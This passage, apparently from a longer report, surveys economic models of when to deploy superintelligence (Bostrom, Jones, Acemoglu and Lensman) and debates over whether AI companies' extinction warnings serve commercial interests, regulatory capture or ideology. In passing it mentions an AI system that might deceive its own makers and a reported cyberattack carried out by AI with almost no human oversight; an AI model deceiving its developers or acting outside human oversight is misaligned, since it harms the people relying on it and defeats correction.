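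"Now or never" is also a poor description of the choice, since people could wait until AI is safer. Bostrom's next model allows for this. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the risk afterwards (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

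or no time at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

When safety work hardly helps, waiting costs lives and buys little. When it helps very quickly, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only in between, and only if the danger starts out high. (If the risk is extreme and barely falls at all, it is better never to launch.)

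These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom, for mathematical convenience, gives everyone the same constant yearly risk of death. At that rate, one person in 40 would die in the first year, or about 200 million people, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own figure for daily deaths. Most people alive are young enough to survive a few years' delay. With the actual death rate, a 20% risk that fell by 10% a year would justify waiting several years instead of eight months. The model's basic logic still holds after this correction.

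Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers could then test the system itself and get its help. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to hurry to that point and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying the system, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Accelerationists who cite the paper only to support speed omit the pause.

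Bostrom is wary of pauses that governments impose earlier. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, and if computer chips improved during a pause, AI might advance suddenly once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. A developer ahead of its rivals could more safely use its lead to take precautions, but he notes that such leads are now only a few months.

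Curing ageing without superintelligence would weaken the case for haste. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, since most people could then expect to live that long.

It would be a mistake to treat Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a conversion to accelerationism. Between 2003 and 2026 he changed which people the calculation counted, not his view of how bad extinction would be, and his earlier paper had already indicated where that change would lead. In the preface to the online version of the 2026 paper, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but had set this aside to avoid making the text even longer. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue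 that the person-affecting stance was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.

One weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient agrees to risk only their own life, while launching superintelligence would risk the lives of 8 billion people, most of whom would have no say. Bostrom shows that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But he does not say who may choose for everyone, and a calculation of average life expectancy cannot settle that.

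### Jones on growth and extinction

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mostly in years of life, whereas economists usually measure them in income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in an economics journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth.

In his first model, AI makes each person's consumption, meaning the goods and services they use, grow by 10% a year. American growth has averaged about 2%. But each year of running the AI carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep running it as long as

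*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for an average American, because studies of what people will pay to avoid danger imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, and average consumption is around $40,000. A 1% risk therefore costs as much as losing 6% of a year's consumption, and the AI provides growth of 10%, so it is worth running. If the risk is 2% a year, the cost is 12% and society should switch the AI off at once.

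As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption. With the risk at 1%, society should stop running the AI when this ratio, *v*, reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with *γ* (gamma).

When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches an upper limit. At that value, an average American life today scores 6 on Jones's scale, and a life of infinite consumption would score only 7.

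| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The same technology, with the same yearly danger, justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction on the first assumption and a one-in-25 chance on the second. Economists mostly set *γ* at 1 or more, and Jones finds the results for 1 and below unappealing. In the second model, if *γ* is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in return for infinite consumption.

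In that second model, people take a single risk when they adopt AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting, and adds the possibility that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| What AI brings | *γ* near 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
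| 10% growth and lives twice as long | 57.2% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and lives twice as long | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2, even infinite wealth is worth only a 7.1% existential risk, because utility has a ceiling. Raising utility from 6 to the ceiling of 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%, if consumption otherwise stood still. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, so much of the gain would come anyway, and the acceptable risk falls by half.

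Longer lives change the answer far more than greater wealth does. More money adds little for a person who already has plenty, but a second century of life can be worth about as much as the first. Jones says longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both concern how long people live. For anyone with *γ* at 2 or 3, greater wealth is therefore a weak reason to take risks with AI, and better medicine is a much stronger one. Andreessen promises both, but his argument about preventable deaths supports his conclusion better than his argument about prosperity.

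Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's calculations, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI doubles them. The second result is compatible with Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, despite appearances, because the two make different comparisons. Jones compares using AI with never using it, so refusing it means shorter lives for every future generation. In Bostrom's paper, delay only postpones the benefits. Anyone who wants to wait for safer AI and then use it is making Bostrom's comparison, so the 91.2% figure is not an argument against them.

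Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", so his models cannot be used to decide whether society should stop AI. They also leave out work that could make AI safer, and they count a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would think it much worse. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses that make AI safer. In August 2025, a correction to the code showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

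### Why a better technology can call for more patience

In Jones's model, the acceptable risk always rises when AI brings faster growth. But in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found conditions in which a more productive technology should spread more slowly. They describe an economy of many sectors, such as schools, banks and hospitals. Each can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses.

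They assume that the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities. For example, a program that writes better also produces better disinformation. They also assume that some sectors can't stop using the technology after a disaster, and that people learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever come. In their numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and the average wait is 20 years if a disaster is coming. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

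It is then best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. They calculate that in year 40 the new technology should be in about 78% of sectors at the slower rate of improvement and 30% at the faster one.

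Faster improvement strengthens the case for precaution, even though it makes the technology more valuable. It makes a future disaster worse for every sector that cannot reverse its adoption of the technology, so a precaution prevents more harm. It also puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay now gives up a smaller share of that benefit.

If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, there would be no reason to wait once the new technology was better than the old. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about dangers at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. That may be wrong for AI, because some faults appear only in everyday use. They acknowledge that learning from use might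 justify early experiments in a few sectors.

The main difference from Jones is that Acemoglu and Lensman tie the damage to capability, so a more capable AI adds to both the benefit and the danger. In Jones's model, extinction is equally likely whether AI brings 10% growth or infinite consumption, so greater capability adds only to the benefit. Someone who expects AI to become far more powerful can use either model, but has to decide whether the power to do good comes with a matching power to do harm. For cyberattacks and biological weapons it plausibly does, since knowledge that helps a defender often helps an attacker too.

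Their model also gives a reason not to leave the pace to AI companies. A firm that gets the profits but bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, even if it judges the risk correctly. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous sectors while allowing it in others.

### The same risk under different assumptions

Two people could agree that transformative AI is coming and that it carries a 10% risk of extinction, yet disagree completely about what to do.

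| What counts | What a 10% risk means |
|---|---|
| All possible future people (Bostrom, 2003) | Removing it is worth a delay of 100 million years |
| Faster growth, with *γ* at 2 (Jones) | Too high, since the limit is 4.9% |
| Faster growth and lives twice as long, with *γ* at 2 (Jones) | Acceptable, since the limit is 29% |
| The lifespans of people now alive (Bostrom, 2026) | Acceptable, since the limit is 97% |

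If the conditional risk were one in a million, going ahead would be the better choice in almost every row except the first, and even the utilitarian of 2003 would wait only about a thousand years to eliminate the risk. So Andreessen's conclusion follows from his belief that the danger is close to nil. But someone who values only the lives of people alive now, and expects AI to lengthen them greatly, can favour speed while taking the danger seriously. That position is more defensible than Andreessen's, and it doesn't depend on whether a machine can want anything.

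Whose lives count is partly a moral question, and better forecasts of AI will not answer it. People who agree about the risk and about morality can also disagree on it, because their prospects differ. Jones points out that people on low incomes gain more from growth than the rich do, and so should accept larger gambles. Bostrom says much the same of the old and the sick. The people who decide how fast to build AI are mostly rich and healthy, so on these models their own interests should make them more cautious than many of the people they say AI will help.

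Both rushing and waiting can do irreversible harm. Extinction is permanent, while people can end a delay when they choose, which seems to favour waiting. But a delay is just as permanent for those who die during it, and it would be permanent for everyone else if a pause never ended, as Bostrom fears might happen. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a pause is short, when it comes at a time researchers can learn a lot, and when people can trust that it will end.

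## The argument that warnings help to sell AI

Amodei and Andreessen disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, but they agree that it will be enormously powerful. Many critics think this agreement matters more than the disagreement. They argue that warnings that AI could end humanity also give customers, investors and governments the impression that AI can do almost anything, and that the companies selling AI profit from that impression.

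### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave this complaint a name, *criti-hype*, in a 2021 Medium essay, "You're Doing It Wrong". Seymour quotes the definition in Jacobin as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's inflated account of what its product can do but calls the product dangerous instead of beneficial. The company's claims then reach a new audience through someone who seems to be its enemy.

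Vinsel was thinking mainly of people outside the industry. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that academics who denounce technology's harms prefer to study the latest "emerging" inventions, which few people use yet. Others have since applied the term "criti-hype" to the sellers themselves. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* introduced it with the remark that people predict ruin "when they're selling something", and Seymour applies it to Coxon and Hubinger. The charge is harder to prove against sellers. An academic who relies on a press release knows only what is in it, whereas a researcher at Anthropic can test the models. An accurate claim isn't hype, so anyone who accuses that researcher of criti-hype must first show that the claims about the models are inflated.

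*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) discusses software that supposedly detects people's emotions. Early drafts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which would require such software to work very well. Campaigners got lawmakers to look instead at the harm it was already doing. The historian David Brock calls dangers that depend on a technology working very well "wishful worries", or problems "it would be nice to have", a phrase that Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas quote in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023). Whether extinction by superintelligence is a wishful worry depends on whether anyone can build superintelligence, which the label doesn't settle.

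### How promises attract money

Sociologists were studying the effects of such claims long before ChatGPT. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* explains that their field, the sociology of expectations, looks at how ideas about a technology's future arise and spread outside formal planning. Brown and Michael (2003) argued in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when it still needs funding but nobody has shown that it is useful.

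Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher, described in the 1990s how a promise turns into an obligation. Suppose a laboratory promises a better battery to win a grant. Once a funder agrees, the laboratory has a target to meet and the funder has a decision to defend. Rival laboratories may join in for fear of missing out. All of them now act as though the battery is coming, which makes it more likely to come. Van Lente also co-edited a 2006 collection of such research. Its introduction, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), describes how expectations guide people's work, attract investment and assign duties.

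A warning can draw money into a field and create jobs for people who promise to manage the danger. But it also puts a burden on the company that gives it, which most advertising doesn't. If Anthropic says its technology might kill everyone, journalists and lawmakers can ask every year what the company has done about that.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applied these ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" lasts longer because it concerns a distant, vaguely defined future that nobody can check. He draws on work by van Lente and others which found that technologies with vague uses attract more varied hopes and recover more easily from disappointment. If one use fails, supporters of a technology that might do anything can always name another, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin either works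 or doesn't. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks frightening predictions help to keep AGI hype going because they make the technology seem urgent and its makers seem responsible.

His account explains how belief in AGI could survive without evidence, but he also treats AGI as infeasible, which is the point in dispute. He wrote in August 2025 that it had no clear path to profit. A year later, Anthropic's annual revenue was running at $65 billion, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). That doesn't prove that AGI is near, but the companies are no longer selling only promises about the distant future. His argument that such forecasts are hard to check is stronger. Hubinger gave a date and a number, but everyone being alive in ten years wouldn't clearly show that a forecast of "more than 10%" was wrong.

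### Danger as proof of power

The simplest commercial argument is that warnings make AI sound more capable to customers. If an expert says that AI may become able to kill everyone, listeners will conclude that it can handle much easier work, such as answering emails. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that people will let AI into every part of their lives only if they think it is extraordinarily good, and that a technology capable of causing extinction sounds as good as any technology could be.

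But it is doubtful that buyers who think a system is powerful will also think it useful. An office manager who wants software that gets the invoices right has reason to avoid a system that might deceive its own makers. Serazio's research also fits the argument badly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Commercials he describes invite people to let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Companies advertising to ordinary consumers seem to prefer reassuring them to warning them.

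The argument works better in cybersecurity, because a model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can also help the bank repair them. A warning about such a model is close to a product demonstration. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, dismissed the alarm as "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to a post by Aisle, an AI security company, that said smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. If Aisle was right, Anthropic's model was less special than it seemed, but the danger was greater, because more people could afford a model capable of such analysis.

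Talk of existential risk may also help AI companies recruit staff. Bristow and colleagues list this among its benefits to companies, saying that such talk makes the work sound important. They add that media companies gain too, since frightening stories draw readers.

### Danger as a reason to invest

Investors need a bigger story than customers do. Serazio points out that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history to justify the money invested in them. The danger then becomes a reason to spend that money quickly. The argument is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be somebody careful, who will need as much computing power as their rivals. In Jacobin, Seymour traces this reasoning to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, when fear of AI was part of the case for competing with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.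 Ten years later OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in one round, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls the largest ever for a private technology start-up.

A warning that AI could kill everyone can make it a more attractive investment. Suppose an investor thinks AI has a 10% chance of becoming hugely profitable. A warning persuades her that the chance of AI that powerful is really 20%, but that in one in ten of those cases it would kill everyone. She now sees an 18% chance of a huge profit, so the investment looks almost twice as good as before. Financially, extinction is no worse for her than bankruptcy, because she can't lose more than she put in.

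This shows that a warning could attract investment, but it doesn't show that the companies need one. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), describes a simpler pitch, in which AI does a worker's job and the employer and the AI company each get half of the saved salary. That could be worth trillions even if AI never killed anyone. Andreessen also invests in AI while putting the risk of extinction at practically zero. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, about twenty times its yearly revenue at the time. A price that high requires high expectations, but those could rest entirely on AI's benefits.

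### Rules that only large companies can meet

The economist Bruce Yandle supplied the usual model for this charge in 1983. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because closed shops couldn't compete with illegal liquor. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, stresses that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have been enough to get a ban. They needed the Baptists to give politicians a respectable reason to pass one. The two groups didn't have to coordinate or like each other.

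The pattern is much older than Prohibition. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* mentions London weavers who got a rule about cloth into Magna Carta. He concluded that industries often want regulators to give them "protection from competition", while the public thinks the rules exist for its benefit (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). Economists call it *regulatory capture* when firms shape rules to their own advantage in this way.

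Andreessen (2023) has a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation kept out new competitors. Andreessen wants the big AI companies to build as fast as they can but to be unable to form a government-protected cartel.

Such a rule favours large companies because much of the cost of complying is the same for every company. If testing a model costs $10 million, that is about 0.015% of a year's revenue for a company taking in $65 billion, but 10% for one taking in $100 million, which may give up. Exempting firms below a certain revenue would remove the problem, so the details of a proposal are better evidence of capture than a large company's support for it.

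### The accusations against Anthropic

By mid-2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed licensing AI systems above a certain level of ability, though he too said he opposed regulatory capture, as Fortune (2023) reported. That October LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying". He feared that a few companies would control AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

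The best-known accusation came on 14 October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Clark's essay on optimism and fear, in which Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

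Anthropic's record on regulation gave Sacks's claim some support. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. It was also the only major AI developer to support SB 53, a Californian law that requires the leading developers to disclose more about their work. But SB 53 put its burden on those developers, including Anthropic, so supporting it is weak evidence of an attempt to damage start-ups.

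Later in 2025, LeCun made the more specific charge that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He was replying to Senator Chris Murphy, who had called for tougher regulation after Anthropic published findings about a cyberattack that, it said, AI had carried out with almost no human oversight.

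The charge of capture is most plausible for open models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so it competes directly with companies that sell access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) explains that its developer can't withdraw it or add new safeguards later, which Amodei considers a danger but supporters consider the purpose of releasing it openly. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not.

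Amodei answered that he had never asked for a ban. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he admitted that one would protect American developers like his own from competition but said this had never been his goal. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments, mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and a crackdown on "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. All three could hold back Anthropic's competitors, and the crackdown would directly protect its investment. But they could also make AI safer, so they fit Andreessen's account of the bootlegger and Amodei's account of himself equally well.

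The quarrel resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Kahn reported Amodei's response that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies, including itself, and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models. Sacks then wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Amodei's answer is good for start-ups, since a company that can afford to train one of the world's best models can probably afford to test it. It is weaker for open models, whose developers may earn little from them and can't correct a fault once people have downloaded the model.

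Even a rule that helps large companies may be worth having. Kahn points out that food safety rules are probably easier for restaurant chains to handle than for small restaurants, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. The accusers also had their own interests. Meta had released open models while LeCun worked there, and Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists. Yandle's model also applies to campaigns against regulation, where the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in free markets.

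### Attention drawn away from present harms

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Scientists had found evidence that smoking was harmful, and the executives decided to respond by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) writes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that other industries copied this method for decades. He argues that AI companies have found a new method, which is to talk about much greater harm that their products might do later instead of casting doubt on the harm they do now.

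Kayser-Bril's main example is the European AI Act. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and false information, and the proposed law threatened AI companies' profits. That March, Musk and other executives signed the open letter calling for a pause, but none of them paused. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States, and she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to derail a high-speed railway in California.

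For warnings to help companies in this way, talk of future danger must draw attention away from present harms. Politicians must then ask the companies for help, because nobody else seems to understand the danger, and this must lead to weaker rules for the companies. Kayser-Bril shows that some of these steps happened in that order, but not that one caused the next. Von der Leyen had other reasons to go easy on AI companies, such as fear of falling behind America, and the Act still became law in 2024. Researchers have since tested whether worry about future danger reduces concern about present harms.

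Exaggeration can also cause harm directly in the present. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, argues that inflated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and that people who don't know the technology well are more likely to trust it when it is wrong. Hospital staff who have heard that AI is nearly superhuman may check its answers less carefully. Enthusiastic sales talk would have the same effect, so the objection applies to exaggeration in general.

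Concern about the future does not always suit AI companies, either. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published in Jacobin two weeks earlier, Garrison Lovely treats the existential risks as real and concludes that managing them means challenging the industry's concentrated power.

### Selling on purpose and selling by accident

Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report that says its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that the company can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same in a report about AI that improves itself. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop building at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

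Newport's dilemma leaves out people who believe the warnings and also believe that one company stopping alone would make things worse. The comparison with Ford hides this possibility, because a rival's truck can't set fire to Ford's customers, but a rival's superintelligence could kill Anthropic's. Newport is still right to be suspicious of this excuse for continuing, because any company in a race can use it, including the most reckless.

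A company could also benefit from warnings without asking anyone to lie. It could hire people who sincerely fear AI, let them speak when their fears make its products sound impressive, and discourage them when the fears threaten sales. According to Seymour, Anthropic had approved Hubinger's statement. If so, Hubinger's honesty doesn't explain why the company approved it. Some warnings may also help to sell AI without any strategy behind them. Bristow and colleagues think that well-meaning academics and campaigners can unintentionally promote companies' interests just by talking about existential risk.

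The claim that warnings help to sell AI becomes harder to test as it gets broader. If every warning helps, whoever gives it and whatever they intend, then we can learn nothing about a person from the fact that their warning helped. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* gives the industry a larger role, treating the extinction story as one "imposed by the AI industry itself". But I. J. Good was giving such warnings in the 1960s, when there was hardly an AI industry.

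Defenders of the warnings sometimes rely on poor evidence too. Some critics have charged that Musk raised the alarm for commercial reasons. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made that charge. But he could have had a commercial motive before anyone accused him of it. It would be more useful to know what Musk had to sell when he gave the money, and whether he would have given it if he had nothing to sell.

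### Why a deadly product is hard to sell

The main objection to this argument is that companies normally hide the dangers of what they sell, because governments ban deadly products and customers avoid them. Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. If fear were good for business, tobacco and nuclear companies would probably have used it to sell their products.

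AI companies have reason to fear bans. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. TechCentral.ie reported that LeCun, a critic of Anthropic, compared the move to banning the printing press. Anthropic's warnings may not have caused the restriction, but the restriction showed that the American government was willing to keep a leading model from paying customers. According to Kahn, Britain then began studying what it would cost to lose access to such models. Customers who might lose access at any moment have good reason to look for another supplier.

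Some investors also think the warnings are bad for business. On the podcast with Sacks, Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI, which had fed opposition to data centres and created difficulties for AI companies, and he called for a more positive message. Amodei disagreed that he was to blame. He attributed AI's unpopularity to a lack of trust and said the companies had not yet kept their promises to benefit the world. Still, if the warnings were an effective sales campaign, one would expect investors like Baker to welcome them.

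The reply is strongest against the idea that danger attracts customers. It is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company seeking protection wants rules that stop short of a ban. A warning can also be about a product that is not yet on sale. Hubinger was worried about future models, not present ones. A company can therefore sell today's model as safe while warnings about future models make the company sound important. The Ford in Newport's example could not have done this, because its dangerous trucks were already on the road.

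### What the commercial explanations predict

If warnings serve a commercial purpose, they should come from particular companies at convenient times and accompany particular demands. Some of this would also happen if people were simply worried, since a worried company would speak up while lawmakers were drafting rules. Warnings are therefore most useful for telling the two motives apart when they harm the interests of the person or company giving them, or come from someone with nothing to sell.

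| How the warning helps | Who should warn most | When | What they should lobby for |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advertises AI's power to customers | Companies with a leading model to sell, especially for cybersecurity | Around product launches | Freedom to sell the model despite the danger |
| It justifies investment | Companies that depend on outside money, more than those that can pay from profits | Before funding rounds and share sales | Government help in winning a race, such as quick approval of data centres |
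| It brings rules that favour large companies | Market leaders with closed models | When cheaper or open rivals are catching up | Licences and tests without exemptions for small or open developers |
| It draws attention away from present harms | Companies facing lawsuits or new laws over those harms | While courts and lawmakers are deciding | Voluntary rules, or laws that cover only future systems |

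## The argument that warnings come from belief in the technology, and what the history shows

The commercial explanations hold only if somebody profits from the warnings. Other critics think most people who give the warnings are sincere, and object to their beliefs instead. These critics say that people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it share something close to a religion, in which a superhuman machine is coming and will either save humanity or destroy it. Newport makes a brief version of this charge when he guesses that an ideology of salvation drives the AI companies.

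The critics' charge confuses enthusiasm, which is wanting powerful AI, with expectation, which is thinking it will come. A doctor can expect an epidemic without wanting one. If expecting powerful AI leads to alarm, that is not odd, since people respond that way to any danger they see coming. The charge matters only if wanting powerful AI produces the alarm.

### The TESCREAL ideologies

The fullest version comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published a paper on it in 2024. It covers seven overlapping movements:

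- *Transhumanism* aims to enhance people through technology, up to and including indefinite lifespans.
- *Extropianism* was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- *Singularitarianism* is the belief that superhuman, self-improving AI will soon transform the world.
- *Cosmism*, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space.
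- *Rationalism* is a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people think more clearly.
- *Effective altruism* is the movement to which most of the safety organisations Karnofsky found in 2016 had ties.
- *Longtermism* holds that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

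*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) describes how Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, followed reporting on who funded whom, and used histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the TESCREAL movements share roots and many members, that all of them expect paradise or apocalypse, and that they share the old eugenicists' prejudices and preoccupation with IQ. They also found that billionaires had put tens of billions of dollars behind these ideas.

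In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres argues that fear of AGI grew out of hope for it. Believers picture a future of abundance and immortality, with trillions of people living among the stars, and they see AGI as the most direct way to get there. As AGI seemed to come closer, some of them began to fear that it would kill everyone instead. A longtermist would count the trillions of people never born as a much greater loss than the 8 billion killed, so extinction seems worse to people who expect a larger future. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but calls the profit motive "only part of the picture". In this account, Andreessen and Yudkowsky share a worldview but disagree about how likely AGI is to cause extinction.

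Some people reason this way, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, but a warning about extinction doesn't depend on that reasoning. Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that people who worry about AI generally expect it within decades. Nobody seems to have changed how they live over a one-in-a-billion chance because of the number of digital minds at stake.

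Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. A medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, but they are still separate parties. Torres applies the label "TESCREAList" to anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. That would include someone who buys malaria nets on effective altruists' advice and reads rationalist blogs, even if they had no wish to live for ever.

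Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't are freer to worry about the climate. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so a person can reject the whole bundle and still want to stop AI research. Bristow and colleagues report the related reply that preventing an AI catastrophe would be worthwhile whatever else the people who first worried about it believed.

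### A shared premise

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also group AI's promoters with its prophets of doom. In *The AI Con* (2025), they describe a meeting in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, asked his guests for their p(doom), the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe, and got answers from 0 to 90%. They think such figures rest on fantasy and distract people from harms such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that both camps believe AI is real, imminent and inevitable. One camp adds that it will kill us all and the other that it will solve all our problems, which she called the same position "with just a different twist at the end".

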